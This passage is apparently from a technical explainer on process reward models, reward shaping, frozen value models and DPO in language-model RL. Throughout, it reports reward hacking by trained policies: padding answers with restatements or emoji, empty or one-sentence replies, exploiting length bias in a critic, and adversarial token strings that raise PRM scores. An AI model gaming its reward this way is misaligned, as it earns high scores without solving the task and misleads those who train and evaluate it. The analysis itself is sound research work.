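Summing the scores puts the padded wrong answer far ahead, although every score in the table is accurate. The mistake is to use a prediction of reward as a reward, as in the three-state trap. Adding the outcome reward narrows the gap, but the first answer still trails by 2.8 to 4.8. If the reward for a correct answer were 5, the first answer would lead by 6.8 to 4.8, but three more restatements would put the padded one ahead again. With room for 100 steps, the best policy would restate A 98 times and then answer correctly, and the ending would contribute only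 a small part of the total of about 80.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem either. The padded wrong answer averages 0.69, and the correct answer that opens with B averages 0.6.

Using differences between step scores as rewards gives no reward for a restatement, but still gives +0.3 to the answer that stops after A. Using the minimum step score gives that unfinished answer as high a reward as the best correct answer, and gives the correct answer that goes through B a much lower reward.

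### The shaping theorem

Adding extra rewards to guide an agent is called reward shaping, and it caused trouble long before language models. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early agents kept returning to any area that paid a bonus if leaving it cost them nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form of bonus. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each reward

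$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

They proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Conversely, they proved that any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment.

For an episode of $N$ steps, the proof takes one line. In the shaped return, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

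$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,(r_t + F_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions can affect $\Phi(s_N)$ but not $\Phi(s_0)$, because they determine where the episode ends but not where it starts. Grześ gives an example with two final states that have rewards of 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 and $\gamma = 1$, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to go to the state with a reward of 0. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

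In the table, this means keeping the outcome reward $R$ and setting the potential of the finished answer to zero. Every total is then $R - 0.5$, so the correct answers get $+0.5$ and the other two, including the one that stops after A, get $-0.5$. If the program also adds the PRM's score for the finished answer to the reward, that score becomes part of the training objective alongside the verifier's.

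The condition also applies to answers that hit the length limit. Suppose the program sets the potential to zero for finished answers but leaves it at 0.8 when the text breaks off after A. Breaking off then earns a reward of $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, the same as finishing from A earns on average. If the PRM overrates the prefix at all, breaking off earns more than finishing does on average.

In text generation, the prefix contains every earlier step, so the running total of the scores is a function of the prefix and can serve as a potential. The differences between successive values of this potential are the step scores. Summation therefore fails only at the terminal condition, because the program never subtracts the accumulated total at the end. If it subtracted the padded answer's 4.8 on the last step, restating A would gain nothing.

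Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe an earlier method that makes this repayment. They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a bonus for exploring unfamiliar parts of the game, along with two other methods that also preserve the optimal policies. Preserving the optimal policies does not guarantee that training will find one quickly, and none of the three methods did better than using the unmodified bonus.

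### What a safe step score can add

With $\gamma = 1$ and a terminal potential of zero, the shaped reward from a given prefix to the end of the answer is

$$R - \Phi(s_t).$$

In a plain policy gradient, the PRM's score therefore acts as a baseline, like a critic at $\lambda = 1$. GRPO usually gives every token the answer's total reward, so shaping would add the same constant to the total for every answer in a group, and subtracting the group's average would remove it.

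A step score can do more than reduce noise only if the training algorithm gives less weight to later rewards, as it does when $\lambda$ is below 1. The PRM's errors then affect the expected update, as a critic's errors do, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Shaping also fits the textbook advice to put knowledge about how to reach a goal into the initial value estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that stores action values makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards or starts with action values based on the potential.

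A reward model that has learned people's expectations about the future can be safe to use as a potential even if it would be dangerous as a reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply this idea to simulated robots. A small model compares pairs of images, and a second network learns a potential from its choices. These choices are often wrong, but in theory wrong choices only slow learning. The potential stays below 0.9 in an environment where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the last step always has a positive reward.

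### Scores that change during training

A PRM may need retraining as the policy changes. According to Müller and Kudenko, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that shaping remains safe when the potential changes over time. However, the scores cancel only if the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. If a PRM scores step A at 0.8 on arrival and an updated version scores it at 0.6 on departure, every answer that passes through A during the update keeps an extra 0.2.

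Scoring each finished answer all at once, with one version of the PRM, avoids this mismatch. It can still occur with agents that work for hours, because the PRM may be updated several times during a single attempt. Müller and Kudenko recompute all stored shaping rewards after each update, so that the rewards for old attempts also come from a single version.

A second danger arises when the PRM learns from the same answers it scores. The program should score each batch before training the PRM on it, for the same reason that PPO computes advantages before updating the critic.

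Learning a potential to imitate an arbitrary bonus is also risky. Researchers proposed a general method for doing this in 2015, but Forbes and colleagues cite later work showing that it does not always preserve the optimal policy.

### Repetition and its remedies

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed padding in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct when they trained it on maths questions with PPO, generating eight answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and every step also earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM had learned from hard labels based on eight completions per step, following *Math-Shepherd*.

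The answers became longer and contained far more steps. One answer began with plausible headings that scored above 0.9, continued with single words and emoji, and collected a total of 146 points. The PRM scored the last of these steps at only 0.1 to 0.2, but any positive score raised the total, so adding poor steps still increased the reward.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, where the model scored 24.9% before training.

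| Reward added to correctness | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.58% |
| Outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Sum of step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |
| Clip | 30.30% |
| Delta | 30.68% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

The normalization, which *DeepSeekMath* had used for step scores, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Clip and Delta are Gao and colleagues' own remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

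$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, the padded answer scores 0 for each restatement and $-0.8$ for its ending. Adding steps can never raise the total, but a policy can now avoid penalties by writing fewer steps.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's. It drops the last step's score, so the second-to-last step keeps its full score. The step rewards then add up to the first step's score, so padding cannot increase an answer's total. But Delta subtracts in the opposite order from the shaping theorem. Each step's reward depends on what the policy writes next, whereas the guarantees that Forbes and colleagues review require a shaping reward that doesn't depend on future actions.

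Under Delta, the reward from a given step to the end is that step's own score plus the outcome reward. After A, the average reward is $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ for finishing immediately and 4.8 for restating A first. The deduction for the restatement falls on the step before it, so it does not affect the update that makes the restatement more or less likely. Delta therefore still rewards delaying the end, but by at most one step's score instead of an amount that grows with every repetition. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because no step then has a positive score.

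Both remedies prevented the collapse, but adding a PRM helped only slightly. With 5,000 test problems, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, so the 0.86-point gain in the last row could be due to chance. Compared with training on correctness alone, Clip and Delta together raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points in five of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and lowered it by 0.4 points in the sixth.

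### DeepSeek-R1's verdict

In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on R1 listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training pipeline. DeepSeek acknowledged that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the added computation. The report gave no measurements to support this judgement.

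PRIME addresses the labelling problem by doing without step labels, and it updates the PRM as the policy changes. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested a published 7-billion-parameter PRIME model on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 48.9%, compared with 48.0% for a model trained from the same base with only a verifier. The two projects used different training recipes, so the comparison shows that PRIME can train a competitive model, but not that its step scores caused the small lead.

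### Paying only for the worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame reward hacking by PRM-trained policies mainly on summation. Since best-of-$N$ selection often judges an answer by its worst step, their method, PURE, uses the same rule for training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its return, and later steps get zero. To implement this, they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

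$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The program then adds up the weighted scores as usual. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, step scores of 0.8 and 1 give a total of 0.82, close to the minimum. The total cannot exceed the highest step score, no matter how many steps the answer has.

Unlike shaping, taking the minimum changes which answers are best. With value scores, it penalizes a correct answer for opening with B, so a PRM that judges correctness suits this method better. Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K.

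The runs started from three Qwen2.5 models and used about 8,000 MATH problems. One set used a verifier on every problem, another used only the PRM, and a third used the PRM on every problem and the verifier on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM, verifier on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
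| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(For the second model with the PRM only, Cheng and colleagues print 49.3, but the five scores beside it average 48.3.)

With summation, training on the Qwen2.5-Math models collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifier. By step 80, the average score had dropped to about 30, well below its starting value. The PRM had given higher scores to the solution steps that planned an answer than to those that carried out the plan, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The runs that used the PRM matched the verifier-only run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. That figure counts updates, not computing time, so it excludes the time spent running a 7-billion-parameter PRM on every answer.

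These results are only a limited answer to DeepSeek's verdict. At step 270, the PRM-only policy began to earn higher scores while its accuracy fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their PRM-only runs. They call reward hacking inevitable when the PRM is the only source of reward. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run, so it doesn't show the later drop in accuracy. The combined method's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, on which it solved nine more than the verifier-only model. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead was 0.6 points. All the experiments were in mathematics, where an answer divides into steps more easily than in general reasoning, and the models were far smaller than R1.

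The table's third answer shows the final failure. The policy learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. A PRM of this type processes text from left to right, so a step's score cannot depend on whether anything follows it. Such a reply contains no mistake, so its minimum step score is high. In the combined run, checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this failure.

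Cheng and colleagues found another failure when they subtracted an average reward at each step. Answers with more steps lost more reward in total, so the policy learned to put everything into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of grading steps. The baseline caused this, not the PRM. As with GRPO's division by answer length, a detail of the calculation changed the training objective.

In a run with doubled step rewards, the verifier accepted some long, repetitive answers because they still reached the correct result. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such answers. Giving these answers a reward of zero didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

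### High scores without right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, removed the verifier and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The reward was its score for the last step. This is the difference form with no outcome reward, because the differences add up to the last score minus a constant. The other run used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which looks for the first error, and the reward was the minimum step score.

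With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so the drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gained in training, and they attribute this share to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't be credited to good reasoning, because nearly all the solutions were still wrong. A test on ordinary solutions would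 probably have missed the sensitivity to style that training exposed, since rewording such solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average.

They also searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. A string of 100 tokens, optimized on eight solutions, raised the small Skywork PRM's average score on eight new ones from 0.305 to 0.924. The 7-billion-parameter version's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM's fell. Yet the policy exploited the Qwen PRM most completely. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding tokens cannot repair a step that already has a low score, but a policy can avoid low scores by leaving out every step that might contain an error. Resistance to an attack on fixed solutions is therefore weak evidence that a policy will not exploit the PRM during training.

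The experiment covers two PRMs and a single small policy. The AIME problems were so hard for this policy that it produced few correct answers to learn from, and even a perfect verifier might have improved it little. The low accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much ability the PRMs destroyed. The rise in reward is more informative because it shows that a policy can earn almost the full reward from either PRM without solving the problems. A verifier would have given the one-sentence reply no reward.

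## Training against a frozen value model

A policy can score near the maximum on a process reward model while solving almost no problems. Two recent methods still train a policy on a learned value alone, with no reward model or verifier during policy training. Both freeze the value model beforehand, so they test whether predicted reward can replace actual reward.

With a verifier that gives 0 or 1, exact values would be enough to guide a policy to a correct answer if the original model has any chance of reaching one. A prefix's value is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities, so at least one next token has a value no lower than the prefix's own. In the running example, a policy that always picks the token with the highest value under the original model starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8 with opening A, and never falls below 0.8 after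 that. A finished answer has a value of 0 or 1, so this one must have a value of 1.

Graded rewards weaken the argument. If one opening always leads to a score of 0.6 and another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability, their frozen values are 0.6 and 0.5. The policy picks the first opening, even though the best answer begins with the second. With or without graded rewards, the values must also be exact at every prefix the policy might reach, which no trained network achieves.

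### Decoupled value policy optimization

When training on human preferences, developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices and then train a critic to predict its scores. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges these two stages. Its method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), trains a value model on the preference data, freezes it, and updates only the policy.

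The value model estimates $Q_\phi(\tau, s, a)$, the return to expect after token $a$ at prefix $s$. The extra input $\tau$ is a sample of a policy's questions and answers, meant to indicate how that policy behaves. Training minimizes

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_t + Q_{t+1} - Q_t)^2\big],$$

where $Q_t$ is short for the model's estimate at token $t$, and the reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token. The final reward is the answer's score in UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers from several models, or simply $+1$ for a preferred answer and $-1$ for a rejected one. During policy training, the frozen $Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, a_t)$ takes the place of PPO's advantage.

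This number is in effect a prediction for the next prefix, and no score for the finished answer ever corrects it. DVPO therefore depends on its value model as heavily as PPO does at $\lambda = 0$. Ignoring clipping, leaving out the baseline adds noise but no bias.

Huang and colleagues argue that training a value model directly is "informationally equivalent" to training a reward model first, because the preference data are fixed, the reward model learns only from them, and the critic learns only from the reward model. Their lemma states that if pretrained values and values derived from a reward model are both close to the current policy's true values, the policy updates they produce are close to each other. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, since any two accurate estimates of the same quantity must roughly agree.

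The lemma doesn't establish that a frozen value model stays accurate as the policy changes. A critic trained alongside the policy learns nothing new about what people prefer, but value also depends on what the policy would write next, and each new batch of answers contains information about that. Huang and colleagues reply that rewards are largely the same whichever policy produced the answer. This holds for finished answers but not for prefixes, since opening B has a higher value when a better policy continues it. The input $\tau$ could supply information about the policy, but Huang and colleagues list only prompts, responses and scores as training data in their experiments, and later describe the value model as policy-agnostic.

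Their illustration raises a doubt about the token values. Two answers to a question about Beijing both begin "Beijing is", but one continues correctly with "not an island" and the other wrongly with "an island". The model gives the word "is" $-0.26$ in the correct answer and $-0.62$ in the wrong one, and they present the lower value as a penalty for an incorrect token. But the text up to and including "is" is identical in both answers, so a value computed from that prefix should be identical too. A different $\tau$ for each answer might explain the gap, but the correctness of the words that follow cannot.

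In the paper's tests, DVPO nevertheless scored highest on all three chat benchmarks for all four starting models. The table gives the results on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers.

| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 10.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 10.3 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.6 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
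| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 39.2 |

With the 8-billion-parameter base model, DVPO also used less memory per processor than PPO (60 GB, down from 79) and took less time per step (48 seconds, down from 70). Huang and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, and one of the leads over PPO is only 0.1 points. For the two Instruct models, the value model learned from answers scored by an existing reward model, so those results don't show that developers can do without a reward model.

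The evidence about the value model itself is indirect. On held-out pairs of answers, the value model gave the preferred answer a higher value 68% of the time, compared with 61% for PPO's critic. This test measures agreement with human preferences about finished answers, whereas PPO's critic is meant to predict the scores its own policy will get. Huang and colleagues didn't check either model's predictions against fresh completions.

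### A critic in place of the verifier

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same for problems with checkable answers. In their method, reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), a frozen critic supplies the policy's reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems for 800 steps, using ordinary PPO with a verifier. During those steps, the critic learned from 563,200 verifier-labelled answers. With $\lambda = 1$ and rewards of 0 or 1, it learned to estimate the chance of success. They then continued training the policy from step 700 without the verifier, using the frozen critic from step 800.

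The critic's score at the last token determines the reward, and its scores at earlier tokens serve as the baseline. If an answer hits the length limit, the last score predicts whether the answer would have succeeded.

Li and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The frozen critic reached 0.96 when they pooled answers to all problems, but only about 0.84 when they compared attempts at the same problem.

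The gap arises because most pooled pairs come from different problems, where knowing which problem is easier is usually enough to rank the pair correctly. Suppose again that a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the rest 5% of the time, and that a critic outputs 0.95 or 0.05 from the problem alone. Its pooled AUC is 0.95, but its AUC within a problem is 0.5 because all attempts at that problem get the same score. Li and colleagues' critic behaved much like this early in an answer. After 256 tokens, its pooled AUC was already 0.96, but its AUC within a problem was 0.53. The AUC within a problem rose to 0.84 by 4,096 tokens.

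The AUC within a problem matters more for training, since the baseline removes most of the effect of problem difficulty. Even 0.84 somewhat overstates how well the critic ranks answers, because those cut off at the length limit are rarely correct and so are easy to rank below finished ones. Among finished attempts at the same problem, the AUC was about 0.75.

### Length correction and the cut-off

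Using the critic's score directly as the reward taught the policy to stop reasoning. Answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points. Meanwhile, the gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70, with the score always the higher of the two. Some decline in score with length is legitimate because long answers are more often wrong. But the score also fell with length among answers with the same outcome, from 0.92 to 0.61 for correct answers and from 0.37 to 0.17 for wrong ones.

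A policy that writes long answers and is right half the time would score an average of $0.5 \times 0.61 + 0.5 \times 0.17 = 0.39$. If it switched to short answers and was right only 20% of the time, its average would rise to $0.2 \times 0.92 + 0.8 \times 0.37 = 0.48$, even though it would solve fewer than half as many problems.

Li and colleagues correct the score $v$ for the answer's length $\ell$ and then reduce it to 0 or 1:

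$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The correction $b(\ell)$ is the amount by which scores at length $\ell$ differ from the average for answers with the same outcome. The cut-off $c$, about 0.52, was chosen so that the rule accepted the same share of answers as the verifier. The rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the 512 labelled answers used to fit it.

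The table compares versions of the reward on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, ordinary PPO | 25.0 | 21.7 | about 0 |
| Critic's score, no correction | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| Critic's score, weak correction | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| Critic's score, moderate correction | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
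| Critic's score, full correction | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |
| Corrected and cut to 0 or 1, mean of three runs | 25.7 | 21.2 | −2% to −7% |

Without the cut-off, the policy exploited any remaining dependence of the score on length, making answers longer or shorter, whichever raised the score. The fully corrected score produced both the highest peak and the lowest final accuracy in the experiments. By the end of that run, 97% of the training answers hit the length limit, and an average answer stated its result 68 times, up from 1.8. The average score stayed close to the true success rate throughout, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. A cut-off at 0.6 without length correction also failed, as answers shrank by 20% in 100 steps. With both the cut-off and the length correction, a policy gains nothing by raising an accepted answer's score, and training remained stable for more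 than 300 steps.

### How far the parity goes

After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four tests and ordinary PPO 41.8%. The starting policy had scored 40.0%, so training with the verifier added only 1.8 points. With so small a gain, the experiment can show that RFPO did no harm, but it is a weak test of whether training with the critic can improve the policy as much as training with the verifier. Three RFPO runs gave similar results, but PPO was run only once.

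The forecasts for unfinished answers may be the method's most useful feature. Li and colleagues lowered the length limit to 4,096 tokens, at which about half of the answers in each batch were unfinished, and refitted the correction. RFPO then averaged 47.6% on two tests during training and used 264 GPU-hours, while PPO under the same limit averaged 46.6% and used 327. PPO with the original limit of 5,120 tokens averaged 48.3% but used 388 GPU-hours. Each figure comes from one run.

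At the original limit, an RFPO run of 300 steps takes 281 GPU-hours, 107 fewer than PPO. Preparing the critic took about 940 GPU-hours, in a run that also produced the starting policy. If a developer needed that run only for the critic, it would take about nine RFPO runs to recover those hours.

Li and colleagues tested one model family at one size, only on mathematics. They name only one training set, of about 17,000 problems, so the critic had probably been trained on many verified attempts at the same problems on which it later replaced the verifier. Learned rewards are attractive mainly because they might work on problems without reference answers, and this experiment doesn't test that.

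### Consulting the value while writing

A value model can also steer a finished policy without changing its weights. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the critic that developers normally discard after PPO and used it in Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Before writing each token, their program explores possible continuations up to 50 times. At each prefix $s$ in the tree, it follows the token that maximizes

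$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}.$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to the prefix, and $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the prefix extended by $a$. The formula favours tokens with high estimated value and tokens to which the policy assigns high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The critic scores each new prefix, and the program averages that score into the values of the earlier prefixes on its path through the tree. The most visited tokens are then the most likely to be chosen.

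Searching with the critic during generation raised the success rate from 52% to 87% in a task that asked for positive continuations of negative prompts. Generating 50 complete continuations and using the critic to pick one gave no improvement, so the gain came from using the critic during generation. For a chatbot, the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75, and it fell to 1.70 when the critic was replaced with the reward model, which had learned to score only finished text. By a simple estimate, 50 explorations per token make generation about 100 times slower, though reusing part of the search tree can reduce the slowdown.

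More recent systems use the value model less often. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions labelled only by their outcome. The search extends each partial solution with two different blocks of 4,096 tokens and keeps the one the value model scores higher. It then picks the final answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by the value model's scores. With a budget of 256 solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 45.7% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 39.7% for a plain majority vote. Weighting the votes without any search gave 43.2%, so the search accounts for 2.5 points of the six-point gain.

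The value model was trained on completions from that same small model, and it helped stronger models less. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the search beat a majority vote by an average of 1.4 points, but on AIME 2025 it scored 59.6%, below the vote's 67.0%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the training data, and they recommend training a new value model for stronger policies.

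*KARL* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search document collections. A 4-billion-parameter value model, trained on the outcomes of the agent's own attempts, picks the better of two candidate steps at every turn. The gains varied more from task to task than the gains from running several attempts in parallel and combining their answers.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a value model or a PRM started well ahead of plain repeated sampling but lost its lead as the number of samples grew. In one comparison, repeated sampling overtook it at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. A likely reason is that search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one that the model scores far too highly. If 2% of candidate steps are overrated this way, a pool of two contains at least one of them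 about 4% of the time, and a pool of 32 about 48% of the time.

### When value and verifier disagree

RFPO's critic learns about correctness only from the verifier, and the verifier has no influence after the critic is frozen. If a developer then corrected a faulty reference solution, the policy's training would not change.

RFPO uses the same critic as baseline and as reward, and its errors have very different effects in the two roles. Training uses $\lambda = 1$ and one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect and errors in the baseline cancel. Apart from the normalization of advantages, the expected update therefore increases the average of $\hat r$, which is

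$$P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{wrong but accepted}) - P(\text{correct but rejected}).$$

The policy can raise this total by solving more problems, by writing wrong answers that the critic accepts, or by avoiding correct answers that it rejects. Estimates from Li and colleagues' training logs show that the true success rate on training problems rose from about 52% to between 53% and 54% over 300 steps of RFPO, compared with a rise from 52.2% to 55.8% under ordinary PPO. The share of answers that RFPO rewarded began 0.5 to 1 point above the true success rate and ended 4.5 to 5.4 points above it, so most of the increase in reward came from disagreement between the critic and the verifier.

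The critic's AUC on the policy's new answers showed no significant decline, so it could still rank answers about as well as before. The policy had moved towards wrong answers with scores just high enough to pass a cut-off fitted to its earlier behaviour. In a run where the verifier scored a random half of the answers, the final excess was only 1.3 points.

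## Value information inside the trained policy

Developers usually discard the critic after training, and GRPO never trains one. The remaining policy can still contain value information in its token probabilities, when compared with those of the reference model, and in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at every token. If training reached its optimum, the information in the probabilities can be derived algebraically, but finding out what the hidden states contain requires experiments.

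### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

For one prompt, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Section one stated which policy does this best, without a proof. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

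Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z,$$

and substituting this for $r(y)$ in the first formula gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and the objective's maximum is $\beta\log Z$.

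In the running example with $\beta = 1$, $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.86$ and $\log Z \approx 0.620$. The optimal policy answers correctly 73.1% of the time, up from 50%. Its average reward is 0.731 and its average penalty is 0.111, which leaves 0.620, the same value as $\log Z$.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for $r(y)$ expresses the implied reward in terms of the policy, apart from the constant $\beta\log Z$. That constant is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that preference training doesn't need it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the constant cancels. Putting the implied reward into the usual loss for reward models gives

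$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)\Big].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss on a fixed set of human choices. It needs no separate reward model, no critic and no new answers from the policy during training. Each pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that is larger the more the implied rewards favour the rejected answer. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when every implied reward is zero. It falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer's implied reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and matched or beat it in summarization and simple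 dialogue.

A small $\beta$ turns modest preferences into large changes in probability. A three-to-one preference corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy reaches that gap by multiplying the reference model's odds of the preferred answer against the other by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

The loss also does not determine the absolute probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The loss falls, even though the chosen answer is now half as likely and a probability of 0.149 has moved to answers that no annotator compared.

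### Advantages, token by token

DPO treats a whole answer as one choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the same policy contains at each token. The derivation uses the soft value $W(s)$ from the discussion of implicit process reward models, which averages $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's completions of a prefix and converts the result back to the scale of the reward. For a finished answer $W$ is simply the reward, and for the bare prompt it is $\beta\log Z$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each continuation by $e^{R/\beta}$, so the probability of a token rises or falls with the average of that factor over everything that can follow it. With reward only at the end,

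$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal policy's advantage with the KL penalty included, so an optimal policy encodes advantages in its token probabilities even if it was trained without a critic.

In the running example, the soft values at $\beta = 1$ are 0.620 at the start, 0.865 after A and 0.295 after B.

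| Step | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.5 | 0.639 | +0.245 |
| Opening B | 0.5 | 0.361 | −0.325 |
| Correct ending after A | 0.8 | 0.916 | +0.135 |
| Wrong ending after A | 0.2 | 0.084 | −0.865 |
| Correct ending after B | 0.2 | 0.405 | +0.705 |
| Wrong ending after B | 0.8 | 0.595 | −0.295 |

The correct answer that opens with A has a total of $0.245 + 0.135 = 0.380$, which is $1 - 0.620$. The correct answer that opens with B has the same total because the verifier gives both answers the same reward.

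The ratios give differences in value, so finding the values themselves requires one more piece of information. If we know that the correct answer earned a reward of 1, subtracting 0.380 from 1 gives the soft value of the prompt, and adding the ratios to that value one by one gives the value of each later prefix.

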